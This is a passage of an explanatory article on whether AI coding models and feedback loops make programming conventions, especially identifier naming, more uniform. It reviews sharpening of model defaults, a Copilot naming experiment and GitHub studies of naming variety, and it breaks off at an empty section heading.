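# Can feedback between people and AI models make human culture more uniform? The case of programming conventions

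## What is a programming convention, and what would it mean for AI to make it uniform?

A programming convention is a shared way of writing code that programmers follow partly because others do, even though they could write the code differently. Conventions range from small ones, such as how to join the words in a variable's name, to larger ones, such as which ready-made library to use for drawing charts. Programmers used to pick these habits up from colleagues, textbooks, style guides and one another's code. Many now also work with AI models that write code, and a few models serve a very large number of people. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether the models make people's code more like the models' own output, and whether later models, trained on what people publish, strengthen that effect. The same question arises for speech, prose and art, but code leaves a better record.

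### Conventions

Naming is the simplest example of a programming convention. A programmer who wants to store the maximum length of a password has to give that value a name, or identifier. Most programming languages don't allow spaces in identifiers, so programmers join the words in other ways, such as max_length (snake_case) or maxLength (camelCase). Either name is an arbitrary label to the computer.

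*The Economics of Convention* (H. Peyton Young, 1996) defines a convention as behaviour that is "customary, expected and self-enforcing". Everyone conforms, everyone expects the others to conform, and each person does best by conforming as long as the rest do. Driving on the right is the standard example. Driving on the left would work just as well if everyone did it, but not for one driver alone. Shared behaviour with no real alternative is not a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives eating and sleeping as examples.

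Code contains both kinds of regularity. Go Wiki's *Go Code Review Comments*, a page of standard advice for the programming language Go, sets out a convention of writing a certain kind of name as maxLength rather than MAX_LENGTH. The same page warns against generating cryptographic keys with the package math/rand, because its output is too predictable. If every Go programmer heeded that warning, Go code would become more alike, but the reason for heeding it would apply even to a programmer working alone.

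Groups can settle on one option without meeting to decide. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) models this process as a coordination game, in which players gain by matching one another. The game is repeated over many rounds with different players. Each sees an incomplete record of what earlier players did, picks the best reply to it, and occasionally makes a mistake. Young proved that when mistakes are very rare, the population will typically play the same equilibrium almost all of the time over the long run. Programming conventions could therefore become more uniform without AI, which complicates any comparison of code from before and after AI models arrived.

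*Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) similarly describes programming style as a consensus that emerges from many local decisions. It defines a coding convention as any restriction on the form of code that the language's grammar does not impose. It divides these restrictions into laws, which someone has stated and enforces, and mores, the unspoken common practice of a project. Mores are hard to follow even for insiders, because that requires seeing the whole codebase (all the code in a project) and each programmer sees only parts of it.

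A Python programmer who writes maxLength still gets a working program, so breaking a coding convention has milder consequences than driving on the wrong side of the road. The penalty is social, and much of it comes in code review, where colleagues read a change before it is accepted. Allamanis and colleagues examined 169 reviews at Microsoft from 2014 and found comments about conventions in 38% of them and about names in 24%. One reviewer objected that the names res and str conveyed too little, and the final version used queryResults and queryStrings.

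### Standardisation before AI

Programmers were deliberately making their code more uniform long before language models could write code. *PEP 8* (van Rossum, Warsaw and Coghlan, 2001), the main style guide for Python, recommends lowercase names with underscores for functions and variables. It allows camelCase, which it calls mixedCase, only where that style already prevails. It treats consistency with the guide as important, consistency within a project as more important, and consistency within a single module or function as most important. It recommends neither single nor double quotation marks for text, and advises programmers only to pick a rule and stick to it.

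Programmers can still disagree with a written style guide. Allamanis and colleagues counted at least 167 separately maintained variants of the style guide for the Ruby language. In their collection of Java projects, they found 349 different configuration files for a single formatting tool.

Automatic formatters removed much of that room for choice. A formatter is a program that rewrites the layout of code (spacing, line breaks, the position of brackets) to fixed rules. Go has come with one, gofmt, since its early days. Gerrand (2013) reported in *go fmt your code* that about 70% of the Go packages in a survey already followed gofmt's layout, and according to the Go Wiki page, almost all Go code now uses it. Word Aligned's *Gofmt knows best* (2016) opens with a remark by Rob Pike, one of Go's designers: "Gofmt's style is no one's favorite, yet gofmt is everyone's favorite". Its benefit is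 that it ends arguments about formatting issues, which Go's guide, *Effective Go*, describes as "the most contentious but the least consequential".

Other languages followed. *The Uncompromising Code Formatter*, the home page of the Python formatter Black, tells users that they "cede control" over the details of layout, and Black deliberately offers few configuration options. Prettier's developers, whose formatter is used mostly for JavaScript, say that by far the biggest reason to adopt it is to end debates about style. They quote an early user who thought that every major JavaScript project had adopted it within two months of its announcement. This is an enthusiast's claim on a promotional page, but it gives an idea of how quickly Prettier spread.

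Uniformity in code is not new, and many programmers don't see it as a loss. But formatters differ from AI models in that their rules are fixed, teams adopt them openly, and they control layout but not the choice of words. It is therefore safer to look for AI influence in names than in layout, where formatters could easily cause a fall in the variety of spacing. Names are also easy to observe and measure. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (Tamura and Tsugawa, 2026) studies them on GitHub as a visible part of coding conventions.

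Allamanis and colleagues extended automation to naming. Their tool, Naturalize, learned a codebase's conventions and suggested names that fit them better. An early worry was that such a tool would cause the "heat death" of a codebase by replacing rare, informative names with common, uninformative ones. In their test, Naturalize at reasonable settings suggested a more familiar name for only about 20% of the identifiers that were missing from its training data. It also normally learned from the project it was used on, so it made each project more consistent with its own existing code. A model trained on everybody's code could make different projects more like each other.

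### Language models, assistants and agents

Naturalize used a language model, which assigns a probability to any sequence of words or symbols. The model calculated the probability of each symbol from the four before it. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are much larger, but they also assign probabilities to what comes next. Developers train these models on large amounts of text and code, and they produce new code by adding one likely fragment after another.

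After this first training comes post-training, in which developers refine the model for particular tasks and kinds of behaviour, partly using human feedback on its answers, as the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes. Both stages shape the model's defaults, meaning what it tends to produce when a request leaves a choice open. For example, someone who asks for a function that finds the longest word in a file usually doesn't specify the function's name, so the model has to supply one.

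A coding assistant is a tool that uses a language model to suggest or write code. A coding agent is an assistant that carries out whole tasks. *The End of Code Review* (2026) describes it as a language model that repeatedly uses tools to read and edit files and run commands and tests until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are examples. Agents matter for conventions because a programmer who delegates a whole task may never read most of the names in the resulting code, while one who accepts suggestions one at a time at least sees each name.

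### Why code is a good test case

Programming leaves a detailed public record that everyday conversation does not. Much of the world's code is public, especially on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their projects. Each saved change, or commit, carries an author and a time, though rewriting a project's history can alter both. Software can also pick out every function name in thousands of projects and count the underscores.

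Many choices in code also make no difference to what the program does. The code formatter Black relies on this, and checks after each run that the reformatted code is equivalent to the original. When programmers' habits change on such a choice, it is much less plausible that they simply found something better. However, renaming a function that other people's programs call will break those programs, and van Rossum and colleagues tell programmers not to do so just for style. The choice of library is even less a matter of pure convention, because libraries differ in speed and reliability as well as popularity.

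Programmers also choose widely varying names, so naming could become much more uniform. Feitelson and colleagues, in *How Developers Choose Names* (2021), asked programmers to name the same things and estimated the chance that two of them would choose the same name. If a share *p*ᵢ of people choose name *i*, that chance is the sum of the squared shares, Σ*p*ᵢ². For example, if half choose `size`, a quarter `length` and a quarter `count`, the chance is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625, or 37.5%. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024) found a median chance of only 6.0% across the variables in its experiments. The most popular name for a variable made up only between 6% and 45% of the answers.

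Public code is still a partial sample, because companies keep much of their code private. Researchers can also only partly tell how much public code was written by models.

### A moved average and a narrowed spread

Three Python projects that use snake_case for 20%, 50% and 80% of their function names could become "more uniform" in two different senses.

| | Project A | Project B | Project C | Average | Average gap between two projects |
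|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 40 points |
| Spread narrows | 45% | 50% | 55% | 50% | 7 points |
| Average moves | 40% | 70% | 100% | 70% | 40 points |

Only the narrowing is homogenisation, a fall in the variety of practice across a population. In the bottom row, every project uses more snake_case than before, but the projects differ from one another as much as they did. A rise in snake_case therefore doesn't by itself show that code is becoming more alike. The two changes are hard to separate near a limit, though. If each project in the bottom row gained another 20 points, with Project C stopping at 100%, they would stand at 60%, 90% and 100%, and the spread would shrink only because of that cap.

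Whether a convention has become more uniform also depends on which population is measured. Suppose two projects each use snake_case half the time. If one moves to 0% and the other to 100%, each becomes internally consistent, but the difference between their shares goes from zero to the maximum. Similarly, if all Python programmers settled on snake_case and all Go programmers on camelCase, each language would become uniform while the two became more different from each other.

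### The four links of the feedback loop

The larger worry is a feedback loop in which models learn from human output, influence people, and then learn from what those people produce. The loop requires four things to be true, and evidence for one of them gives little support to the others.

A model can make programming conventions more uniform only if its choices differ from people's. If it used each convention as often as people do, relying on it would not change how common each one is. Researchers can test for a difference by giving people and models the same open-ended task and comparing their choices, but this doesn't show whether people follow the model's choices.

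People also have to be exposed to the model's choices, and coding agents are already widely used. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes et al., 2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces that agents leave, such as a credit as co-author of a commit. It estimated that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted agents, which had emerged only in the first half of 2025. A later study of newly created projects, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), found that agents were "already ubiquitous" in its sample and had built a large proportion of the projects almost entirely. It also missed a significant amount of agent activity, so the true level is higher. These findings show how widely agents are used, but not how using them affects programmers.

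People then have to adopt the model's habit themselves. This is called uptake, and it shows in what they write when the model is not supplying the words or code. Public code on its own is weak evidence of uptake because of the composition effect, in which a population's average changes because models write a larger share of the output, even though people write as they did before. For example, if a model that uses snake_case 90% of the time writes half of the function names in each of the projects at 20%, 50% and 80%, the projects move to 55%, 70% and 85%. The average rises by 20 points and the average gap between projects halves, but the figures for the names people write are still 20%, 50% and 80%. To distinguish uptake from the composition effect, researchers need code that people wrote unaided, preferably from the same people before and after they began to use a model.

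Last, the changed human output has to reach the training of later models and alter their defaults. Showing this requires evidence about what the training data contain and how successive models behave. The evidence also has to distinguish this route from a more direct one, since model-written code can enter the next model's training data without influencing any programmer. Model developers may also filter the data or override a habit in post-training, in which case people would have changed but the feedback loop would be incomplete.

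## How could a coding model pull programmers toward its own defaults?

A coding model has to choose many details that nobody specified, and its choices may differ from those most programmers would make. The difference can affect how people program only if the model's choices end up in code that people keep, read or learn from. This could happen in several ways, each of which would leave different evidence.

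### Where defaults come from

Most of a model's defaults come from how often each convention appears in its training data. If most functions in the Python code it trained on have snake_case names, the model gives such names a high probability when it writes Python. These frequencies only approximate people's habits, because training data are not a representative sample of what people write. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) treats gaps and biases in the data as the first reason models lose variety. For code, one likely gap is companies' private projects, whose conventions may be rare in the public code a model trains on.

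Post-training can add habits that were never common among people. In a storytelling example cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A default can therefore come from a single batch of examples. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through the stages of post-training. Many of the differences between the two families, such as stock ways of opening and closing an answer, became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example answers. Later stages enlarged some of these differences and reduced others.

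The tool's settings also matter. One of them, temperature, controls how the tool picks the next fragment of text. At temperature 1, it picks each fragment with the probability the model assigns it. Lower temperatures favour the more likely fragments, and at 0 the tool always picks the most likely one.

Raising the temperature doesn't always restore variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested tasks in which every option should have been equally likely, and more than 94% of calls produced the same option. On some tasks, the model's scores for the options were more than 14 units apart on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to odds of over a million to one. Doubling the temperature would still leave odds of about a thousand to one.

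Finally, the maker of a tool can put instructions before the user's request, in a system prompt that the user normally doesn't see. Small changes in wording can have large effects. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics and varied the request. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35% with the most effective wordings, one of which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The number of different ideas didn't rise significantly. In a coding tool, one line about comments or naming in the system prompt could shift the default for every user at once.

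### Sharpening

Many models pick the commonest option more often than people do. This tendency is sharpening, and for a choice between two options a simple formula describes it:

g(p) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Here *p* is the share of people who choose an option, g(p) is the share of the time the model chooses it, and *k* is the strength of the sharpening. Suppose people choose snake_case 60% of the time. At *k* = 2, the model chooses it 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 69% of the time. At *k* = 4, the model chooses it 0.1296 / (0.1296 + 0.0256) = 84% of the time.

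| People's share | Model's share at k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| 80% | 67% | 80% | 94% | 99.6% |

Temperature is one source of sharpening. For a choice the model makes in a single step, sampling at temperature *T* has the same effect as setting *k* = 1/*T*, so a tool that runs at temperature 0.5 squares the odds.

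With more than two options, the model's probability of choosing each one is its share raised to the power *k*, divided by the sum of all the shares raised to that power. In the earlier example, half of programmers choose the name `size`, a quarter `length` and a quarter `count`, so two programmers agree 37.5% of the time. A model with *k* = 2 would choose `size` two-thirds of the time, and two of its answers would agree 50% of the time. At *k* = 4, they would agree about 80% of the time.

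Under this formula, an even split stays even at any value of *k*, so a model that gives one of several equally good options 94% of the time must have favoured it at least slightly before sharpening. Sharpening also never turns a minority habit into a majority one, so the lighthouse stories need a different explanation, such as an unusual batch of training examples.

Not all models sharpen. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on some datasets, some models produce more varied outputs than the data they should match. This corresponds to *k* below 1, where a model would make the less common convention more common.

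### How human ratings could sharpen a model

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests why post-training would concentrate a model's choices on fewer answers. Much of post-training relies on people rating or comparing answers, and psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters favor familiar answers, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias, the model learns to give those answers even when others are just as good.

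They looked for it in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, and calculated how probable each answer was according to a base model, meaning a model before post-training. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. *Verbalized Sampling* describes the raters' reward, leaving aside a noise term, as:

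r = r_true + α log π_ref

In this equation, r_true is how good the answer really is, π_ref is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. With no bias, α would be zero. The estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

The exponent comes from the way developers train on such rewards. Training pushes the model towards answers with a high reward, while a penalty with weight β keeps it close to the base model. The best solution to this trade-off gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). Substituting the biased reward for *r* adds another power of π_ref, and the result is:

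π_new ∝ π_ref^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true/β)

If two answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for both and cancels out, leaving sharpening with k = 1 + α/β. So *k* is 2 when β equals α, and 4 when β is a third of α. The more freely developers let the model move away from the base model, the more a given bias sharpens its choices.

Programming conventions fit the condition of equal quality unusually well, since max_length and maxLength work identically. But this is an indirect argument about code, because the raters judged the helpfulness of whole answers, not names or layout. The measured values of α also can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on an average probability per fragment of text, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

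Typicality bias is also unlikely to be the only cause. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that some families of models lose most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning, a stage that doesn't depend on ratings in this way. The formula also measures sharpening against the base model, whose defaults may already differ from the habits of working programmers.

### Does model-written code differ from people's code?

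*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared the coding style of five models with that of people. The models, all old by current standards, were GPT-4 and four smaller ones that specialised in code. Each model produced ten solutions to each of 230 Python tasks from real open-source projects. The researchers discarded code that failed its tests or was otherwise unsuitable, which left 1,179 different samples. Three experienced programmers then compared each sample line by line with the original project's solution.

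They identified 24 types of inconsistency, such as using camelCase instead of snake_case or choosing a different kind of loop. Depending on the model, 66% to 90% of correct solutions differed from the human solution in at least one of these ways, and GPT-4's differed most often. The most common difference by far was in which ready-made functions the code called. The models also used fewer blank lines to separate parts of the code.

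Sharpening doesn't easily explain one of the differences. The human programmers tended to use Python's list comprehensions, which build a list in a single expression, while the models tended to create an empty list and add items one at a time. If the people in this sample were typical, the models had reversed a human preference, which the sharpening formula doesn't allow. But the base models' training data may have contained more of the longer form than these projects did.

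Differences in the meaning of names and comments were much rarer, with an average frequency of 7.5%. This figure may understate how much models' names differ from people's, because each task supplied the function's name and parameters, so the model had fewer names to invent.

The study's largest gap is that it doesn't report how often two people's solutions would differ from each other. Programmers asked to name the same thing rarely choose the same name, so a large share of human solutions might also differ from the original in at least one of the 24 ways. Wang and colleagues had two people rewrite the solutions to 42 of the tasks, but used the results to check their list of categories.

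They also concluded that the five models had generally similar styles, because the models departed from human code in similar proportions across five broad groups of inconsistencies. This does not show that the models wrote similar code, since two models could depart from the human solution equally often but in opposite directions. The models differed most in formatting, where the highest and lowest frequencies were 20.5 percentage points apart.

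### Do different companies' models share their defaults?

Programmers who use models from several companies would be pulled toward different defaults if each company's models had their own, but switching between models would make little difference if they shared the same defaults. Most research on whether models share defaults concerns open-ended requests in English, not code.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. The tests included listing unusual uses for everyday objects such as a fork and naming ten words as unrelated to one another as possible. The main comparison used seven models, each from a different developer, to avoid counting closely related models as independent. The models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were. The journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously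 creative* (2026), reports the same finding.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared how 25 models answered 100 requests that people had sent to a chatbot. It collected 50 answers from each model to each request and measured their similarity with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the models. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

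These scores are higher than those of randomly paired answers, which were between 0.1 and 0.2, partly because the random pairs mostly answered different requests. Any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Pairs from Jiang and colleagues' data still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, so some convergence remained.

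Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests. That matters because "time is a river", the models' favourite metaphor, has long been popular with people too. Wenger and Kenett's result is more useful here because it includes people, though the tasks were much more artificial.

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Answers from different providers' models grew more alike over that period. The average distance between them fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the unusual-uses test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on everyday requests.

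Qiu and colleagues measured 25 features of text written by 15 open models from five families, released from 2024 to 2026. Like Patel and colleagues, they found that answers from different models became more alike in overall meaning. But the models moved apart on 14 of the 21 features where the distance between them changed significantly. Their use of lists became more alike, while their vocabulary and their ways of ending an answer became more distinct. Each model's own answers also became more alike on 17 of the 22 features that changed significantly.

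For programming conventions, the form of an answer matters more than its meaning. If code follows the same pattern as prose, each company's models would become more consistent in style, but different companies' styles would not necessarily converge. Programmers who all used one company's model could then become more alike, while users of different companies' models formed separate groups.

### When the model supplies the code

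The most direct way for a model's defaults to enter a codebase is for the model to write the code. Suppose people choose snake_case 60% of the time, and a model with k = 4 writes half of all new code. The overall share of snake_case in new code then rises to about 72%, even if people's own choices don't change. If defaults spread this way, their share should jump when a project adopts an agent, but only in the parts the agent wrote.

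If the team gave up the agent, the team's new code should return to the old mix. But the agent's existing code would remain and might keep influencing programmers, since those who follow the usual advice to match the code around them would be matching the model's code.

Accepting a suggestion without editing it is a slightly different route, because the programmer sees the suggested name and could change it. But thinking of a better name takes effort, and the suggested one may be good enough. If programmers are influenced this way, names should become more alike among people who see the same suggestions, and the effect should end when the suggestions stop.

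Lee, Sarkar and Blackwell (2024), in *Predictability of identifier naming with Copilot*, tested for this effect with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that offers suggestions as a programmer types. Twelve computer science undergraduates at Cambridge each completed three short tasks in Java. In these tasks, they defined parts of a program, such as a character that can move around a grid. The instructions described these parts indirectly to avoid giving away obvious names.

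Each student did one task with Copilot on, one with Copilot off, and one in which they could see its suggestions but had to type out any they wanted to use. The researchers rotated the tasks so four students did each task in each condition. They measured the variety of names by entropy, which is 0 bits if all four students chose the same name and 2 bits if all four chose different ones. For example, for a component that reads and writes data, every student who saw suggestions chose DataSource, while the four without Copilot chose Datum, GetAndSet, Manipulator and QueryData.

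| Comparison | Average difference in entropy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot off, compared with on | 1.04 bits higher | 0.81 to 1.19 |
| Copilot off, compared with suggestions only visible | 0.90 bits higher | 0.69 to 1.09 |
| Suggestions only visible, compared with on | 0.15 bits higher | −0.13 to 0.36 |

A difference of one bit is like halving the number of equally likely names. Just seeing the suggestions produced nearly the whole effect, so the convenience of accepting a name with one key can't be the main cause. Three students said they could have improved on Copilot's names but that it wasn't worth the effort. One of them also described "fighting to break free" of the suggested names.

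Students also replaced the name Copilot suggested only 11% of the time when Copilot was on, and 20% of the time when they had to type the name out. Without Copilot, they replaced the first name they typed 26% of the time. That last figure is not quite comparable with the other two, because a student working alone may reject several names before typing one.

Students using Copilot may have chosen fewer very good names as well as fewer very bad ones. For the character that moves one square at a time, most students with Copilot on chose Movable. Without it, the names ranged from Move, which one researcher judged very bad, to TakesSingleStep, which the same researcher judged very good. The researcher made these judgments informally and knew the purpose of the study.

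The experiment is good evidence that a visible suggestion can change the name a person chooses, but its size and setting limit how far the result applies to ordinary programming. It involved 12 students at one university. With four students per condition, the entropy of the names couldn't exceed 2 bits, and without Copilot it was already close to that limit, so the study may have underestimated the effect. Lee and colleagues also controlled which files were open so that everyone would see the same initial suggestions. In real projects the surrounding code varies, and the suggestions may vary with it, so the effect may be smaller.

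The experiment also didn't test whether the students kept any of Copilot's habits. They named different things in each task, so a name learned in one was unlikely to reappear in the next. Even the students who typed the names themselves could see Copilot's suggestion, so their choices don't show that they had adopted its habits.

### When people pick up the habit

A programmer who sees a coding model name hundreds of functions in the same style may start naming functions that way too. If programmers learn by imitation in this way, the change should be gradual, grow with exposure, and appear in code they write unaided. It would probably be stronger in beginners, who have fewer habits to replace. This is also the clearest case in which the habit would remain, at least for a while, after the programmer stopped using the tool. An experiment on a chatbot's vocabulary tested whether changes in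 people's word choice persist in the same way.

The Copilot result gives one reason to expect imitation, because the students adopted names that they had to type out themselves, which is a form of practice. But if they adopted the names to save effort, they may not have learned anything that would affect their choices once the suggestions were gone.

People who never use an assistant can still encounter a model's defaults in code they read, such as a colleague's change, an example on GitHub, or a project that an agent helped build. If this exposure influences them, changes should spread to non-users after a delay and be greatest in projects that contain a lot of model-written code. Taking away a reader's own tools would not stop the influence, which would last as long as the reader kept seeing the code.

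This pull could easily be weak, however. Lee and colleagues cite eye-tracking evidence that programmers pay less visual attention to AI-generated code, and studies in which users often accepted suggestions without checking them. A programmer who only checks whether the tests pass may not read the names at all. As people delegate more work to agents, there is more model-written code to learn from, but they may read less of it.

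### When projects and teams adapt

Agents can also take their style from people. A model bases each prediction on the text it receives, so an agent that reads a project full of camelCase names is more likely to continue with camelCase. This influence should make each project more consistent while preserving the differences between projects. The project would keep its convention without the agent, since it already had that convention before the agent was used.

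This protects local conventions only where the model can see existing code to copy. In 6.6% of cases in Wang and colleagues' study, the human solution called a function defined elsewhere in the project, while the model reached the same result with built-in functions or other code. They suggested that the model may have lacked information about the project's own functions. A new project has no code to copy, so the model's defaults should matter most there. Agents have already built many new projects almost entirely, so these are a natural place to look for a common style.

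The last route is through the written instructions that teams can give an agent about how to write code for their project. These instructions could protect a convention that the model would otherwise not follow. But a team that is tired of repeatedly correcting the agent might change its rule to match the agent's default, or choose a library because the agent already uses it by default.

Style instructions can make a model produce fewer correct solutions. Wang and colleagues tried four sets of style instructions on one of their smaller models. Its share of correct solutions was 67.0% without them and between 37.5% and 68.5% with them. The model had no special training in following instructions, so current agents may handle such rules much better. Still, any remaining loss of correctness would give teams a reason to accept the model's default.

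Unlike gradual imitation, a change of rules would affect a whole team at about the same time, and the history of the rules file would often show the date. It would also be the most likely of these changes to outlast the tool, because people would follow the rule themselves and enforce it in code review. They could do this without preferring the convention or knowing that it began as a model's default.

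## Has naming in public code become more alike?

Names in public code have grown longer in recent years, and in several programming languages they now vary less between projects. Most of the evidence comes from two studies of GitHub. One tracked how common each naming style was in research code, and the other measured how much naming differed between projects. Neither study could identify which names a model had written, so they show that public code changed but not whether people's own habits did.

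### More underscores in research code

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, collected 22,074 GitHub projects linked in the abstracts of papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post their work. The papers dated from early 2020 to the third quarter of 2025. The projects contained about a million Python, C or C++ files. The team sorted names into formats such as snake_case, camelCase, single letters and names ending in a digit. They calculated each format's share within a file, then averaged across the files in each project and then across projects, so a few huge projects couldn't dominate the result.

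The share of Python function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in the first quarter of 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. The share of variable names in snake_case also rose. Function names got longer, and variable names that were a single letter or ended in a digit became rarer. The name max_length, which models use more often than people do, appeared in a growing share of projects.

The trends in C and C++ were weaker. Snake_case became more common there too, but variable names got shorter on average, even though every model in the experiments preferred longer ones. The sample was also much smaller, with 214 projects in the last quarter compared with 909 for Python, so the averages are less stable. File names showed no clear trend in either group.

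Xu and colleagues interpret the changes as evidence that models affect real-world programming style, because most of the trends are toward the models' own habits. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because their examples of human code were solutions submitted before 2020 to Codeforces, a programming contest site. In one example, a model changed the contest-style names ml and mlt to max_length and current_length. Code that other people have to read would probably have longer names than contest code, so research code could move toward the models' style even if the models had no influence. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the trends began before language models were widely used.

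The mix of projects also changed. Between the first and second quarters of 2025, the number of Python projects from outside computer science fell from 323 to 116, while the number from computer science rose from 520 to 777. Such a shift can change the combined average even if naming within each group stays the same. But snake_case became more common within both groups, so the change in mix can't explain the whole rise.

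### When a model starts from a person's code

Xu and colleagues also simulated two ways of using a model. In the first, six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved Codeforces problems from the description alone. In the second, each model also received a person's correct solution to revise. For each problem, the researchers could then compare the person's program, the model's own program, and the model's revision of the person's program.

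The comparison used two measures. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that two programs share, divided by the number that appear in either. If each program uses four distinct words and they share two, the score is 2/6, or 0.33. Cosine similarity turns each program's words into a list of numbers and measures how closely the proportions of the two lists match. The highest possible score on both measures is 1. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six models.

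| Programs compared | Python, cosine | Python, Jaccard | C/C++, cosine | C/C++, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's and model's own | 0.21–0.27 | 0.29–0.41 | 0.28–0.32 | 0.26–0.33 |
| Person's and revision | 0.50–0.85 | 0.54–0.84 | 0.53–0.80 | 0.45–0.75 |
| Model's own and revision | 0.26–0.38 | 0.35–0.46 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.38–0.42 |

For every model, the revision was closer to the person's program than to the program the same model wrote from scratch. The models differed in how much they changed. In Python, Llama 4 Maverick's revisions had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the originals, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4.1's.

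Some of this closeness is due to the set-up, because the models' task was to revise code that already worked. The scores also cover all the words in a program, so they don't measure how many of the names the person chose survived. But they suggest that the effect of models on public code depends on how people use them. A programmer who asks for changes to existing code will keep much more of its wording than one who asks for a new program.

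### Measuring how far apart projects are

The rise in snake_case may not have made names more alike. A crude test is to draw two Python function names at random and count them as alike if both are in snake_case or neither is. When snake_case's share was 40.7%, the chance of a match was 0.407² + 0.593², or 51.7%. At 49.8%, the chance was 50.0%. By this test, names in research code became slightly less alike, because snake_case went from a minority style to about half of all names.

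Tamura and Tsugawa measured variety directly, using many features of naming at once. Their main sample contained almost 1.1 million public projects in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, Go and Rust. The projects were created between 2015 and September 2025, though the TypeScript and Rust samples start later. The sample left out forks, which are copies of other projects, and projects that were very small or very large.

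They described each project with 27 numbers, nine each for the names of functions, parameters and variables. Two of the nine are the average number of characters and the average number of words. The other seven are the shares of names that:

- have only one word
- have only one character
- have two characters
- use snake_case
- use camelCase
- are entirely in capitals
- contain a digit

The features have different scales, so a difference of five characters in length would outweigh a difference of 0.5 in the share of snake_case. To prevent this, Tamura and Tsugawa cut off extreme values at the 1st and 99th percentiles for each language and rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. The distance between two projects is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their features. The average distance over all pairs of projects created in the same quarter measures how varied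 that quarter's projects are.

Here is a small example with three projects and two features. Suppose the cut-offs for average length are 5 and 25 characters.

| Project | Share of snake_case | Average length | Rescaled share | Rescaled length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 10 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| B | 30% | 18 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| C | 100% | 30, cut to 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Projects A and B differ by 0.30 on one feature and 0.40 on the other, so the distance between them is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.50. The distance is 1.25 between A and C and 0.78 between B and C, so the average of the three distances is 0.84. If C's names had averaged 18 characters, like B's, the average distance would have been 0.76.

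Several of the 27 features overlap. When a programmer replaces `load` with `load_user_data`, the average length, the number of words and the share of snake_case names all go up, while the share of one-word names goes down. A single change in habit can therefore change the distance through several features at once.

### Less variety in recent projects

In Python, the average distance was fairly stable for years and then fell by 19.7%, from 1.389 for projects created in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.115 for those created in the third quarter of 2025. The largest possible distance with 27 features is √27, or about 5.2. If the differences were spread evenly over the features, two typical Python projects would have gone from differing by about 27% of each feature's range to about 21%.

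The other languages also had lower distances in their latest projects, but they took different paths:

- In JavaScript, variety fell in the earlier years, rose again around the early 2020s, and then fell.
- In TypeScript, it rose strongly for years before a sharp fall.
- In Java and Go, it was stable or rising before a noticeable fall.
- In Rust, it changed little, though the latest projects were slightly more alike than those just before them.

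Naming variety in JavaScript and TypeScript changed a lot before language models were widely used, so a recent fall in those languages is less surprising than the one in Python, where variety had been steady. In several languages the decline became marked around 2023 to 2024, when AI tools were spreading, but other changes in how people develop software were spreading too.

The distance also has no direction. If the snake_case shares in the example were 100%, 70% and 0% instead of 0%, 30% and 100%, none of the three distances would change. A fall in the average therefore can't show whether projects are converging on long names, short names or the style that models prefer. Part of the fall could come from Python's snake_case share getting closer to its cap of 100%.

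### Projects that mention AI tools

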